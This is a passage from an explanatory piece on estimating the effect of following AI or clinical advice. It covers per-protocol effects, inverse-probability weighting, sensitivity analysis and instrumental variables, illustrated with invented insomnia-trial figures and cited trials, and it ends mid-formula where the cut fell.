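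But the comparison is still between followers and non-followers. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of deployed systems, including the TREWS study. They decided against combining its mortality estimate with that of another sepsis study because the TREWS study grouped patients by what clinicians did after the alert, while the other compared periods before and after a hospital introduced its system.

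Differences in how easy the diagnosis was could bias the comparison, as could the overstretched wards noted earlier. A clinician can confirm an alert in seconds when a patient has a textbook infection, but may hesitate over a confusing case, and confusing cases may end badly more often. Clinicians may also leave an alert unanswered when a patient is dying and treatment has stopped. But the sickest patients may get attention first, which would make prompt confirmation look less useful than it is. Adjusting for severity corrects for these biases only as far as the records capture their causes.

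The confidence interval doesn't cover any of this, because it allows only for chance. In the Coronary Drug Project, the original adjustment for 40 characteristics still left a gap of 9.4 points between men who took their placebo and men who did not. That trial studied a different disease over a much longer period, and the people adhering were patients, not clinicians. Still, a head start could easily produce a gap of 3.3 points after adjustment.

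Even an unbiased estimate would not measure the effect of the alert, because doctors who already suspected sepsis would have ordered antibiotics without it. A trial that randomises patients to an alert or to usual care avoids both problems. The review by Taj and colleagues includes one such trial, which tested a different sepsis alert that also notified a pharmacist, in 598 emergency patients at a single hospital. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and spent 24.1 rather than 22.5 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. Across the review, all three non-randomised studies reported lower mortality, but only one of the six randomised trials did, partly because most of the trials were not designed to detect a change in mortality.

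### Who takes up algorithmic advice

Selection can begin before anyone has seen the advice. In *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) studied an online tool that helped older Californians choose a prescription drug plan in Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. People already enrolled in a drug plan could choose from 22 for the following year. One version of the tool showed what each plan would mean for the person, and another also showed an algorithm's score for each plan. A control group got neither version.

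About 80% of the people who signed up for the trial and could use the tool did so. They were already keener shoppers, and even without the tool they would have been 17 percentage points more likely to change plans than people who signed up but never opened it. If the tool had no effect, an as-treated comparison would still have shown a 17-point increase in switching.

A different kind of selection affected who signed up. Bundorf and colleagues used machine learning to predict how strongly each person they had invited would respond to the tool. The people whose choices it was predicted to change most were the least likely to join. People with lower incomes and less education were also less likely to take part, and the predicted effects were generally larger among people of lower socio-economic status. Nobody observed how the people who stayed away would have responded, so the effects for them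 are predictions.

Removing the head start would therefore not be enough to show what the tool could do for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool would make 10% of the people who sign up switch to a better plan, and 25% of the people who don't sign up. A perfect study of the people who signed up would give an estimate of 10%. If three quarters of those invited didn't sign up, the average for everyone would be about 21%. A grader that had correctly predicted that average would seem to have overrated the tool by a factor of about two.

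## The effect if everyone followed: per-protocol estimates with adjustment

Comparing followers with non-followers gives the wrong answer, but the question behind it is reasonable: how much good would the recommended action do if people did it? The per-protocol effect makes this question precise. It compares the average outcome if everyone received the advice and carried it out with the average outcome if nobody received it:

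$$\text{PP}(a) = E[Y(a, \text{followed})] - E[Y(\text{none})].$$

The per-protocol effect is hypothetical because in practice no trial has everyone follow the advice. In the invented insomnia trial, 66% of people would recover if everyone did the sleep programme, and 36% recover without advice. The per-protocol effect is therefore 30 percentage points for advice A, compared with 10 for advice B.

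Dahabreh, Ung and colleagues (2024) define the per-protocol effect as the effect of being assigned a strategy and also receiving it, and distinguish it from the effect of the strategy itself (*On the distinction between the per-protocol effect and the effect of the treatment strategy*). With a chatbot, the two could differ. Someone who does a sleep programme after a reassuring conversation may recover partly because of the reassurance, and the per-protocol effect includes that part of the recovery. If advice works only through what people do, the two effects are equal.

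"Per-protocol analysis" can also mean dropping everyone who did not adhere and comparing the remaining participants, as many trialists do. Dunn, Copas and Brocklehurst (2018), in *Superiority and non-inferiority*, report growing scepticism about this practice, because the exclusions undermine the randomisation and trialists vary widely in whom they exclude. Hernán calls per-protocol effects necessary but naive per-protocol analyses dangerous. The Kenyan trial used "per protocol" in another sense, to refer to access to the tool.

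### Why the hypothetical is useful

The effect of giving advice depends on how many people follow it. Murray, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials*, discuss a trial in which about 30% of people declined an invitation to bowel cancer screening. Other populations would decline at different rates, so the effect of the invitation is hard to generalize to them. The effect of the screening itself may generalize better. *Estimating per-protocol effects in external comparator analyses using real-world data* gives a similar reason for estimating per-protocol effects when researchers compare patients in a cancer trial with patients outside it.

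Two clinics gave advice B. Adherence at one was half that at the other, which halved the effect of giving the advice, but the per-protocol effect was 10 points at both. The per-protocol effect is the relevant figure for a grader meant to judge the action.

Low adherence can also hide harm. The Women's Health Initiative trial randomly assigned women to hormone therapy or a placebo. By the sixth year, only about 60% in each group were still taking their pills. Assignment to hormones raised the rate of breast cancer by 25%, but taking them continuously raised it by an estimated 68% (95% confidence interval 24% to 128%). Murray and colleagues argue that a woman who saw only the 25% figure might reasonably complain that nobody had told her the full risk. They add that the absolute increase was small on either measure, at 0.83 and 1.44 percentage points over eight years. A chatbot's harmful advice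 could also look mild if most users ignored it.

International guidance on drug trials, which the American regulator issued as the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), tells researchers to decide before a trial exactly which effect they want. It calls this the estimand. Part of the decision is how to treat "intercurrent events", such as a patient stopping treatment. ECRIN, a European clinical research network, lists the guidance's five strategies for doing so. Applied to the insomnia trial, they give different answers:

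| Strategy | What the analyst counts | Advice A | Advice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Recovery among everyone given the advice | 42% | 43% |
| Hypothetical | Recovery if everyone had followed | 66% | 46% |
| Composite | Recovery, but only in people who also followed | 16% | 37% |
| While on treatment | Sleep until the person stops following | – | – |
| Principal stratum | Recovery among people who would follow either | 80% | 60% |

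The while-on-treatment strategy needs daily records, which the invented trial lacks. Of the other four, advice B does better under the treatment policy and composite strategies, and advice A does better under the hypothetical and principal stratum strategies. An analyst who picks the strategy after seeing these numbers can make the grader look right or wrong.

### Weighting followers to represent everyone

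Suppose 1,000 people receive a demanding sleep programme, and a questionnaire beforehand shows that half of them are motivated. Motivated people are more likely to follow the programme, and they are also more likely to recover whether or not they follow it.

| Group | Followers who recover | Non-followers who recover |
|---|---|---|
| 500 motivated people | 240 of 300 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 500 less motivated people | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
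| All | 290 of 400 (72.5%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |

Following the advice adds 30 points in each group, but the raw gap between followers and non-followers is 42.5 points. The raw gap is larger because three quarters of the followers are motivated, compared with a third of the non-followers.

Inverse-probability weighting removes the imbalance by counting some people more than once:

1. The analyst estimates each person's probability of following from what the log records. Here it is 60% for motivated people and 20% for the others. With many characteristics, analysts usually fit a regression model.
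2. Each follower gets a weight of 1 divided by that probability, which is 1.67 for a motivated follower and 5 for a less motivated one. The 300 motivated followers now count as 500 people, and so do the 100 less motivated followers.
3. Among these 1,000 weighted followers, 400 motivated and 250 less motivated people recover, or 65%. This estimates what would happen if everyone followed.
4. Each non-follower gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of not following, which is 2.5 for motivated people and 1.25 for the others. The weighted recovery rate is 35%.
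5. The difference is 30 points, the true effect.

In symbols, if $e_i = P(D=1 \mid X_i, A_i)$ is person $i$'s probability of following the advice they received, step 3 calculates

$$\hat{E}[Y(a,\text{followed})] = \frac{\sum_i D_i Y_i / e_i}{\sum_i D_i / e_i},$$

where the sums cover everyone who received advice $a$.

A randomised group without advice makes step 4 unnecessary, because its recovery rate estimates the 35% directly. Step 4 is still a useful check. If the advice does nothing for people who ignore it and nobody starts the programme unprompted, the weighted non-followers should recover at the same rate as the group without advice. A clear difference would mean that the weights or those assumptions are wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since it doesn't show how much the non-followers would have gained from the programme.

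### Weighting a comparison of scores

The same weights can correct the test that compares high-scored with low-scored advice only among people who followed the advice they received. Suppose the programme above has the higher score, and another 1,000 people, chosen at random, receive lower-scored advice that is easier to follow. Of these, 80% of the motivated people and 60% of the others follow the advice. Following it raises a person's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, whether or not they are motivated.

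| Advice | Everyone given it | Followers, unweighted | Followers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 47% | 72.5% | 65% |
| Lower score | 42% | 47.1% | 45% |
| Difference (points) | 5 | 25.4 | 20 |

The weighted difference, 20 points, is the true difference between the two actions. Weighting can also expose a bad grader. If the higher-scored programme added only 8 points, its followers would still recover more often before weighting (50.5% against 47.1%), and the grader would pass. After weighting, the rates would be 43% and 45%, and the grader would fail.

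With many pieces of advice, the analyst can draw a weighted calibration curve by applying the formula above to all the advice with a given score. If advice was assigned at random, the curve estimates $b + \mu(s)$, where $b$ is the recovery rate without advice and $\mu(s)$ is the average gain if everyone followed advice with score $s$. Adherence no longer affects the curve. The analyst must still estimate the probability of following separately for each kind of advice, since two suggestions with the same score may differ greatly in how hard they are to follow.

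If nobody randomised the advice, the analyst must also divide by the probability that this person would receive it. This corrects for an adviser who tends to give demanding advice to promising people, provided the log records what made them promising.

### Does advice meet the assumptions?

Weighting works only if the log records every reason for following that also affects the outcome. Randomising the advice doesn't guarantee this, and even a good questionnaire may misclassify some people. If it puts a fifth of the people in each group above into the wrong one, the weighted effect of the programme is 38.6 points instead of 30, so the adjustment removes less than a third of the bias. The check against the group without advice could reveal the error, because 31.7% of the weighted non-followers would recover instead of 35%.

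Murray and colleagues also recommend checking a negative control, an outcome that the treatment can't affect. For example, a sleep programme should not prevent hay fever. If weighted followers report less hay fever than weighted non-followers, the two groups probably differ in some other way, such as general health or a tendency to give cheerful answers.

Weighting also requires that every kind of person sometimes follows the advice, a condition called positivity. In the original insomnia trial, only the most willing fifth ever follow advice A. If the log identified them, everyone else's probability of following would be zero, and their weight, 1 divided by that probability, would be undefined. No follower resembles the other 80 people in every 100, so no weighting can show what the programme would do for them. The 66% figure rests on the trial's stipulation that the programme would help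 them. The data would fit equally well if all 80 recovered under the programme (96% recovery overall) or if none did (16%).

This failure is easy to miss. If the log records only age, and a fifth of people at every age follow advice A, the estimated probability of following it is 20% for everyone, which looks acceptable. The software then returns the raw gap of 47.5 points without a warning.

When very few people in a group follow the advice, the estimate depends on that handful. In the 1,000-person example, the 400 weighted followers are about as informative as 300 unweighted ones. If only 2% of the less motivated people had followed, 10 followers would stand in for 500 people, and the 310 followers would be about as informative as 39 unweighted ones.

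Positivity can fail for the advice as well as for adherence. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou (2023) points out that an algorithm usually gives the same recommendation to everyone with the same recorded characteristics, so the data don't show how those people would respond to a different one. Zhou therefore estimates separately how people respond to a recommendation and what effect the recommended treatment has. Only the responses then have to be extrapolated, by assuming that similar people respond similarly. This works if some people take the treatment without a recommendation and others refuse it despite one. It wouldn't help with a sleep programme that nobody starts unprompted and only the most willing follow. For a chatbot, choosing at random between two replies is a simpler solution.

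Finally, "following" needs a single clear definition, which can be difficult to give even for a pill. In CHARM, a trial of the heart drug candesartan, the protocol required patients to stop if their kidneys began to fail or their blood pressure fell too low. Murray and colleagues therefore count a patient who stopped for either reason as adherent for the rest of the trial. They cite *Per-Protocol Analyses of Pragmatic Trials* (Hernán and Robins, 2017) to support letting patients change treatment when clinically necessary without counting the change as a protocol violation. Adherence was less clear in a trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin. Its protocol required a lower dose when kidney problems appeared, and readers could disagree about whether a patient who stayed on the old dose had adhered.

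Advice from a chatbot is usually vaguer. "Cut down on caffeine" covers both someone who gives up coffee and someone who skips one cup a week. If the first gains 18 points and the second gains 2, an estimate of 10 is the average for an equal mix of the two and may describe neither. The analyst has to write down what counts as following the advice, including how soon the person has to start and what counts as a good reason to stop, such as being too sleepy to drive. If a grader scored the strict version of the advice and most people followed the lax one, even a perfect estimate of the effect would test the grader on advice it didn't score.

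### Adherence that changes over time

Most advice takes weeks to follow, and how people feel along the way affects whether they continue. Murray and colleagues give the example of epoetin, a drug for anaemia in kidney patients. Doctors set each dose according to the patient's haemoglobin, which depends on earlier doses and also predicts survival. Ordinary regression can't correctly estimate the effect of the dose here, whether or not it adjusts for haemoglobin.

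To see why, suppose that half of 1,000 people follow a two-week sleep programme in its first week, for reasons unrelated to their sleep. By the end of that week, 60% of the followers are sleeping well, compared with 20% of the others. In the second week, 80% of those sleeping well follow the programme, compared with 30% of those sleeping badly. People who were sleeping well at the end of the first week have a 60% chance of eventually recovering, and the rest have a 20% chance. Following the programme in the second week adds 10 percentage points to either chance.

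If everyone followed for both weeks, 54% would recover. If nobody followed in either week, 28% would, so the true effect is 26 points.

| Method | Follow both weeks | Follow neither | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore first-week sleep | 62% | 22.7% | 39.3 |
| Compare people who slept equally well in the first week | 70% or 30% | 60% or 20% | 10 |
| Weight by the probability of following each week | 54% | 28% | 26 |

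An analysis that ignores first-week sleep overestimates the effect, because people who are already sleeping well are more likely to continue. Holding first-week sleep constant leads to an underestimate, because the first week of the programme works by improving sleep. Weighting avoids both errors. Each person's weight is 1 divided by the product of their probabilities of doing what they did in each week, given their sleep up to then. Someone who slept badly in the first week but followed the programme throughout gets a weight of $1/(0.5 \times 0.3)$, or 6.7.

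Weighting is one of the g-methods, which James Robins and colleagues have developed since 1986. Another, the g-formula, models how each week's events depend on earlier ones and calculates what would happen if everyone followed the advice. In a trial of HIV treatment, using the g-formula changed the estimated effect of starting early only slightly. Starting early lowered the five-year risk of AIDS or death by an estimated 3.8 percentage points under full adherence, compared with 3.1 by intention to treat.

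The adjustment made more difference in PREDIMED, which compared a Mediterranean diet with a low-fat one and so is closer to everyday advice. Assignment to the Mediterranean diet prevented an estimated 12.9 cases of heart disease or cardiovascular death per 1,000 people over three years (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 21.1). The weighted per-protocol estimate was 21.3 (3.8 to 44.8), and its interval was more than two and a half times as wide.

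These methods need regular measurements. Murray and colleagues cite simulations in which the bias of per-protocol estimates grew as the time between visits increased. Chatbot users return when they choose, which may be when they are doing unusually well or badly. A developer who wants to estimate the effect of sustained adherence would have to contact them on a schedule.

### Reasons missing from the log

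The most serious problem with all these adjustments is that people often follow or ignore advice for reasons only they know. A clinician may override an alert because a feverish child is responsive and drinking, and never record this. Such children tend to recover anyway, so overriding the alert looks better than it is. When clinicians ignore alerts because a patient is dying, overriding looks worse than it is, and an analyst may not know which reason is more common.

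Zhou accepts that private information can violate the assumption but argues that rich records may explain most of people's decisions about whether to follow advice. A sensitivity analysis can then show how much unrecorded reasons might matter. The analyst sets a limit, $\Gamma$, on how far those reasons could multiply or divide a person's odds of following the advice, then calculates which effects are compatible with that limit.

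Among the 1,000 people whose motivation the questionnaire recorded correctly, a $\Gamma$ of 1.5 means that a motivated person's chance of following could be anywhere from 50% to 69%, instead of exactly 60%. Weighting assumed that the 200 motivated non-followers would have recovered as often as motivated followers, 80% of the time, if they had followed. Their failure rate could now be up to 1.5 times as high, 30% instead of 20%, so as few as 140 might have recovered. By similar reasoning, as few as 133 of the 400 less motivated non-followers might have recovered, instead of 200. Adding the 290 followers who did recover gives a worst case of 563 in 1,000, and the best case is 730. Since 35% of the randomised group without advice recover, the effect of the programme lies between 21 and 38 points, before allowing for chance.

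The effect could be zero only if $\Gamma$ were 6 or more. The analyst can judge whether that is plausible by comparing it with motivation, which the log records. If the log had omitted motivation, allowing for it would have required a $\Gamma$ of about 2.7. If the log is missing a second factor just as strong, the effect is still at least 11 points. That would be good evidence that the programme works, but not that it works as well as the grader's score implies.

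Zhou applied this kind of analysis to courts in Cook County, Illinois, where an algorithm recommends which defendants to supervise before trial, including by electronic monitoring. Judges don't have to follow its recommendations. Zhou searched for simple rules that would reduce racial and gender gaps in supervision without many more missed court dates. In the main analysis, the worst-case gap was 0.057 under the existing rules and 0.025 under the best simple alternative. With $\Gamma$ set at 1.247 to allow for judges' private information, a similar set of rules had a worst-case gap of 0.026.

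This is reassuring only if judges' private information has fairly little effect on their decisions. A $\Gamma$ of 1.247 would raise a 50% chance of supervision to about 55%. The data contained age, the type of charge and coarse risk scores, but a judge may also know whether the defendant has a job, a stable home or a relative in court. Such facts may well matter more than a $\Gamma$ of 1.247 allows.

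*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* avoids estimating how much private information matters. In a hiring experiment, it uses the mistakes people made without help to choose recommendations that do best in the worst case. This may be enough to build a useful adviser, but it doesn't estimate the value of following each recommendation, which a grader of actions has to get right.

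Sensitivity analysis also fails when private information makes some people certain to refuse. In the earlier example, advice helps 80 people in 100 by 10 points and harms the other 20, who have an unrecorded condition, by 20 points. If those 20 know about their condition and always refuse, every follower in the log gains 10 points, so weighting estimates a per-protocol effect of 10. The true effect is 4, because it includes the 20 people the advice would harm if they followed it. No finite $\Gamma$ covers this case, because those 20 people have zero chance of following.

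The per-protocol effect here is also smaller, at 4 points, than the effect of giving the advice, which is 8 points because the people who refuse are the ones who should. A grader that had to predict the 4-point effect would be judged on a policy nobody should want. As in the candesartan trial, it would make more sense to define the strategy as "follow this unless you have the condition". The 20 people who refuse would then count as adherent, and the per-protocol effect would be 8 points. To use that definition, the analyst needs to know why each person refused, and the advice needs to state the exception if the grader is to score it.

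## Randomised advice as an instrumental variable

Weighting fails when people follow or ignore advice for reasons the log doesn't record. An instrumental variable can address this problem without a record of those reasons. The analyst finds something random that changes whether people act on the advice, and measures how much outcomes change with it. In a randomised trial of advice, whether someone is assigned to receive the advice may be such an instrument.

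Economists have used instrumental variables since the 1920s. Imbens (2014) explains in *Instrumental Variables* that statisticians began with experiments that assigned fertiliser to plots of land, while economists began with people and firms who choose for themselves. Randomised advice combines the two, because the advice is assigned at random but people choose whether to follow it.

### What the method assumes

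Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, worked out what an instrument can estimate when people benefit by different amounts. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set out the argument for experiments in which some people don't comply with their assignment. Applied to advice, it needs four assumptions, as well as the earlier one that one person's advice doesn't affect another's outcome:

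1. Random assignment: chance decides who receives the advice, so the groups are alike beforehand.
2. An effect on action: the advice changes the share of people who take the recommended action. The analyst can check this if the log records what people did.
3. The exclusion restriction: the advice changes the outcome only by changing whether people take the action. Imbens and Angrist point out that randomisation does not guarantee this.
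4. Monotonicity: the advice may lead people to take the action, but it never stops anyone who would otherwise have taken it.

Monotonicity is easier to understand after sorting people by what they would do with and without the advice:

| Type | With the advice | Without the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Acts | Does not act |
| Always-taker | Acts | Acts |
| Never-taker | Does not act | Does not act |
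| Defier | Does not act | Acts |

Monotonicity means there are no defiers. Without it, advice can appear harmful even when the recommended action helps everyone. Suppose 20 people in 100 are compliers, who would start a sleep programme only if advised to, and the programme would raise each one's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. Another 10 are defiers, who dislike being told what to do and would start it only if nobody suggested it, and it would raise their chance by 30 points. The advice produces 2 extra recoveries among the compliers and prevents 3 among the defiers, so the overall recovery rate falls by 1 percentage point.

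In the invented insomnia trial, nobody takes either action without being advised to, so there are no always-takers or defiers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains that the analyst needs to rule out defiers only when some people in the control group take the treatment. This is usually the case with everyday advice, since anyone can give up coffee without being advised to.

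### The ratio estimate

Let $Z$ be 1 for people who receive the advice and 0 for people who don't. Under the exclusion restriction, the advice doesn't affect always-takers or never-takers, because it doesn't change what they do. If $\pi_c$ and $\pi_d$ are the shares of compliers and defiers, and $\tau_c$ and $\tau_d$ are their average gains from the action, then

$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = \pi_c\tau_c - \pi_d\tau_d.$$

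The advice changes the share of people who act by $\pi_c - \pi_d$. If there are no defiers, $\pi_d$ is zero and the analyst can divide one difference by the other:

$$\tau_c = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[D \mid Z=1] - E[D \mid Z=0]}.$$

The instrumental variable estimate divides the effect of giving the advice by the resulting change in the share of people who take the advised action. Imbens and Angrist call the result a local average treatment effect because it averages only over people whose behaviour the advice changes.

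For advice A, the ratio is 6 points divided by 0.20, or 30 points. For advice B, it is 7 points divided by 0.70, or 10 points. Both are correct for the compliers, whereas comparing followers with non-followers gave 47.5 and 32.9 points.

The method corrects for followers being more likely to recover even without the advice, and it needs no data on motivation. Of every 100 people given advice A, 80 ignore it, and 26 of those recover. Every 100 people in the group without advice must include about 80 similar people, of whom about 26 also recover. Since 36 people per 100 recover in that group, the other 10 must be among the 20 compliers. Compliers recover 50% of the time without advice and 80% of the time with it.

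This calculation can also reveal a false assumption. If 40 of the 80 people who ignored the advice had recovered, the compliers' recovery rate without advice would have come out as (36 − 40)/20, or −20%. In a large trial, this result would mean that the advice had affected people who ignored it, or that some other assumption had failed, but a rate between 0% and 100% wouldn't prove that the assumptions held.

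The log also has to record what people without the advice did. In the earlier variation on advice B, 10 of the 70 people who cut down on caffeine would have done so anyway, so the advice raised the share acting by 60 percentage points. Dividing the 6-point effect of giving the advice by 60% gives the correct answer of 10, while dividing by the 70% who acted would give 8.6. *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) describes an American job training trial in which about 60% of people assigned to training took it, as did about 2% of the control group, so the right denominator is 58%.

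Dividing by the share of compliers doesn't make the evidence stronger. With 1,030 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving advice A runs from about 2 to 10 points, and the interval for the ratio runs from about 9 to 51 points.

### The trap of comparing A with B

An analyst testing a grader may have no group without advice, only people randomly assigned to advice A or advice B. It is tempting to use "A rather than B" as an instrument for "followed the advice". Recovery is 42% with A and 43% with B, and adherence is 20% and 70%, so the ratio is

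$$\frac{42 - 43}{0.20 - 0.70} = 2 \text{ points}.$$

The estimate of 2 points is neither action's effect nor an average of the two, because one action adds 30 points and the other adds 10. The assignment was random and it changed adherence, but "followed the advice" means doing a sleep programme in one group and drinking less coffee in the other.

| What they would follow | People | Follow A | Follow B | Recoveries with A minus recoveries with B |
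|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | 20 | Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Only B | 50 | No | Yes | −5 |
| Neither | 30 | No | No | 0 |

The middle row alone would give an estimate of 10 points (−5 recoveries divided by −50 followers), which is the correct effect of cutting down on caffeine. The top row violates the exclusion restriction. Those 20 people count as followers whichever advice they receive, but 4 more of them recover with A because the sleep programme is better. These 4 extra recoveries lower the estimate by 8 points.

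A more effective sleep programme would make the estimate even worse. If the programme added 40 points instead of 30, recovery with advice A would be 44% and the ratio would be −2, which would make following advice appear harmful.

An analyst could make the same mistake with the UK trial of personal advice from GPT-4o. Participants in the personal-advice groups were 16 percentage points more likely to follow their advice than those in the hobby group, but their well-being at follow-up was 0.02 lower. Dividing −0.02 by 0.16 gives an estimate that following advice lowers well-being by about 0.12. But personal advice and hobby tips recommend different things, so this estimate doesn't measure the effect of following either.

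For the same reason, a grader's score is not an instrument for adherence if it also depends on what the advice recommends. Randomly sending people either the higher-scored or the lower-scored reply doesn't fix this, because the random draw still changes the recommended action. A score that reflected only how easily people follow a fixed recommendation could be an instrument, but it couldn't show which action the adviser should recommend.

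Adding a group that receives no advice solves the problem in the invented trial. The analyst records the sleep programme and caffeine reduction as separate actions, then compares each advice group with the no-advice group. The resulting estimates, 30 and 10 points, apply to different sets of compliers. Subtracting one from the other gives a fair comparison only because, in this invented trial, each action helps everyone equally.

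### When advice affects people who ignore it

Even with a single recommended action, the exclusion restriction is a strong assumption, since advice can reassure or worry people who change nothing. If advice changes the recovery rate by $h$ points among people who don't take the action, and nobody takes it unprompted, the ratio is wrong by

$$\frac{h(1-p)}{p},$$

where $p$ is the share who follow.

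| Effect on people who ignore the advice | Estimate for A (true effect 30) | Estimate for B (true effect 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| Worry lowers recovery by 2 points | 22 | 9.1 |
| Reassurance raises recovery by 2 points | 38 | 10.9 |

The error for advice A is 8 points, compared with less than 1 for advice B, because 80% of people ignore A and the ratio attributes the whole effect on them to the 20% who follow it. The ratio is therefore least reliable for demanding advice. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones) shows that the exclusion restriction is likely to fail among always-takers and never-takers in some common situations. For example, an always-taker for advice B would have given up coffee anyway, but might worry less after a chatbot approves of the plan.

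People can also use what they learn from advice without following it. Suppose 30 of the people who find the sleep programme too hard learn from advice A that habits affect sleep, and cut down on caffeine. This leads to 3 more recoveries, so the effect of giving A rises from 6 points to 9 and the ratio from 30 to 45, even though the sleep programme didn't cause the extra recoveries.

Receiving advice also takes time. A clinician who reads a long alert and dismisses it has less time for the patient. A user who discusses insomnia with a chatbot until midnight goes to bed late, whatever the chatbot recommends.

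A better control group can remove some of these effects. If the control group has an equally long and friendly conversation that doesn't recommend the action, reassurance and time spent should be similar in both groups. The worry and knowledge that come from the recommendation itself are harder to match.

### Partial adherence

Recording partial adherence as nonadherence also breaks the exclusion restriction. Suppose that, besides the 20 people who do the whole sleep programme and gain 30 points, another 20 do half of it and gain 10. Giving the advice now produces 8 extra recoveries per 100 people. Counting only full adherence gives a ratio of 8/0.20, or 40 points, which is more than either group gains. Counting both groups as followers gives 8/0.40, or 20 points, the average gain across the two.

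*Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* (Angrist and Imbens, 1995) extended the method to treatments that people can take in different amounts. If half the programme counts as 0.5, the advice increases average adherence by 0.30 and the ratio is 26.7 points per full programme. The ratio is a weighted average of the gains from each additional part of the programme, with more weight on the parts that the advice leads more people to do. Here it is lower than the 30 points that full followers gain, because people who do half the programme get less than half of that benefit.

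Graded adherence therefore avoids the impossible figure of 40, but the result still depends on how partial adherence is scored. An analyst who counted the easier half of the programme as 0.3 instead of 0.5 would get 30.8.

### Personalisation as an instrument

The UK trial had another randomised feature that looks like a better instrument than the choice between personal advice and hobby tips: whether GPT-4o could see participants' personal details. The feature raised average well-being by 0.05, and the earlier calculation of how much each extra follower would have had to gain is the ratio estimate:

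$$\frac{0.05}{0.777 - 0.736} \approx 1.2.$$

Luettgau and colleagues combined participants' questionnaire answers into a single well-being score. Both 0.05 and the gap of 0.11 between followers and non-followers are differences in how much that score had changed since before the conversation, so a difference in scale doesn't explain why 1.2 is so much larger than 0.11. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so an average gain of 1.2 from following one conversation's advice would be enormous.

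Personalisation is a weak instrument, meaning it changes behaviour very little. The 95% interval for its effect on following the advice runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the ratio is extremely uncertain. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range from about 0.3 to more than 20.

But imprecision probably isn't the whole explanation. If following advice improved well-being by 0.11, 4 extra followers per 100 people would raise the average by about 0.005. Even 8 extra followers would raise it by 0.009, just below the 95% interval for the observed increase (0.01 to 0.08). Chance could still have contributed, since personalisation was the only one of three randomised features that seemed to work.

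The exclusion restriction probably failed because personalisation changed the advice itself. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that it made the advice more feasible and useful. About three quarters of participants would probably have followed the advice whether or not it was personalised, and a gain of only 0.07 for each of them would account for the whole difference in well-being. Like the 20 people who would follow either advice A or advice B, they count as followers in both groups but do different things in each.

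Participants' ratings are consistent with this. On a five-point scale, people who followed personalised advice rated it 1.09 points more helpful than those who didn't, compared with a gap of 0.90 for other advice. Personalisation didn't increase the number of suggestions for a given length of conversation, so the difference was more likely in their content. It's also possible that people felt better because the chatbot seemed to understand them, or that they followed personalised advice more thoroughly, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't show.

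The trial's other two randomised features, safety instructions and instructions to give actionable advice, had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice, so they are even less useful as instruments.

### Randomising reminders instead of recommendations

A better design gives everyone the same recommendation and randomises something else that affects whether they act on it, such as a reminder. Statisticians call this an encouragement design. For example, a chatbot could recommend the sleep programme to everyone and send a random half of them a reminder the next evening. Suppose the reminder raises adherence from 20% to 30% and recovery from 42% to 45%. Dividing the gain in recovery by the gain in adherence gives 3/0.10, or 30 percentage points.

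This is the effect of the sleep programme among people who do it only if reminded. The original advice alone did not persuade them, unlike the 20 people who do it without a reminder. Repeating the experiment with other recommendations would give more estimated effects to compare with the grader's scores. Each recommendation must have the same score with and without the reminder.

Vaccination campaigns already use similar designs. *Using Implementation Intentions Prompts to Enhance Influenza Vaccination Rates* (Milkman, Beshears and colleagues, 2011) describes a company that sent all eligible employees the times and locations of its free flu clinics. Some mailings also asked employees to write down when they planned to go. Asking for both a date and a time raised vaccination by 4.2 percentage points, from 33.1% without a prompt. The recommended action was the same for everyone, so the prompt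 could in principle serve as an instrument for the effect of vaccination on health.

But holding the recommendation fixed doesn't guarantee the exclusion restriction. *Assessing the effect of an influenza vaccine in an encouragement design* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 2000) reanalysed an experiment that randomised encouragement to get a flu vaccine. The encouragement seemed to benefit people who would have been vaccinated anyway about as much as people who were vaccinated because of it. The ratio's estimate of the vaccine's effect would therefore have included benefits that may have come from the encouragement itself.

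People may also influence one another. Hoffmann, Mosquera and Chadi (2025) randomised incentives for flu vaccination among employees of a bank in Ecuador. Employees were more likely to get vaccinated if their co-workers did, so an incentive for one person could affect the behaviour of others. Vaccination didn't reduce sickness absence, possibly because vaccinated employees took more risks. Such risk-taking would not violate the exclusion restriction, because it would be part of the effect of vaccination.

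Changing the wording of advice is more likely to violate monotonicity than adding a reminder, because different wordings may persuade different people. Imbens and Angrist describe two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. Even if one official admits more people overall, he will probably reject some whom the other would have admitted, which violates monotonicity. Similarly, a blunt message may persuade more people than a gentle one but put off some whom the gentle one would have persuaded. A reminder may also annoy some people into doing nothing. Kowalski, in *Counting Defiers*, proposes a way to estimate the number of defiers in an experiment instead of assuming there are none.

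### Weak instruments

Reminders often change behaviour only slightly. The Louisiana Department of Health sent postcards about four recommended vaccines to 208,867 older residents in random order over four months. *The effect of postcard reminders on vaccinations among the elderly* reports a statistically significant but small increase in vaccination.

By the $1/p^2$ rule, a trial with a prompt that raises action by 4.2 points would need about 570 times as many people as one with full adherence. Ngo and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the ratio estimate, assuming that the treatment has the same effect on everyone. If half the people receive a recommendation that increases the share who act by $p$, the limit simplifies to roughly

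$$|\hat\tau - \tau| \le \frac{8\sigma}{p}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

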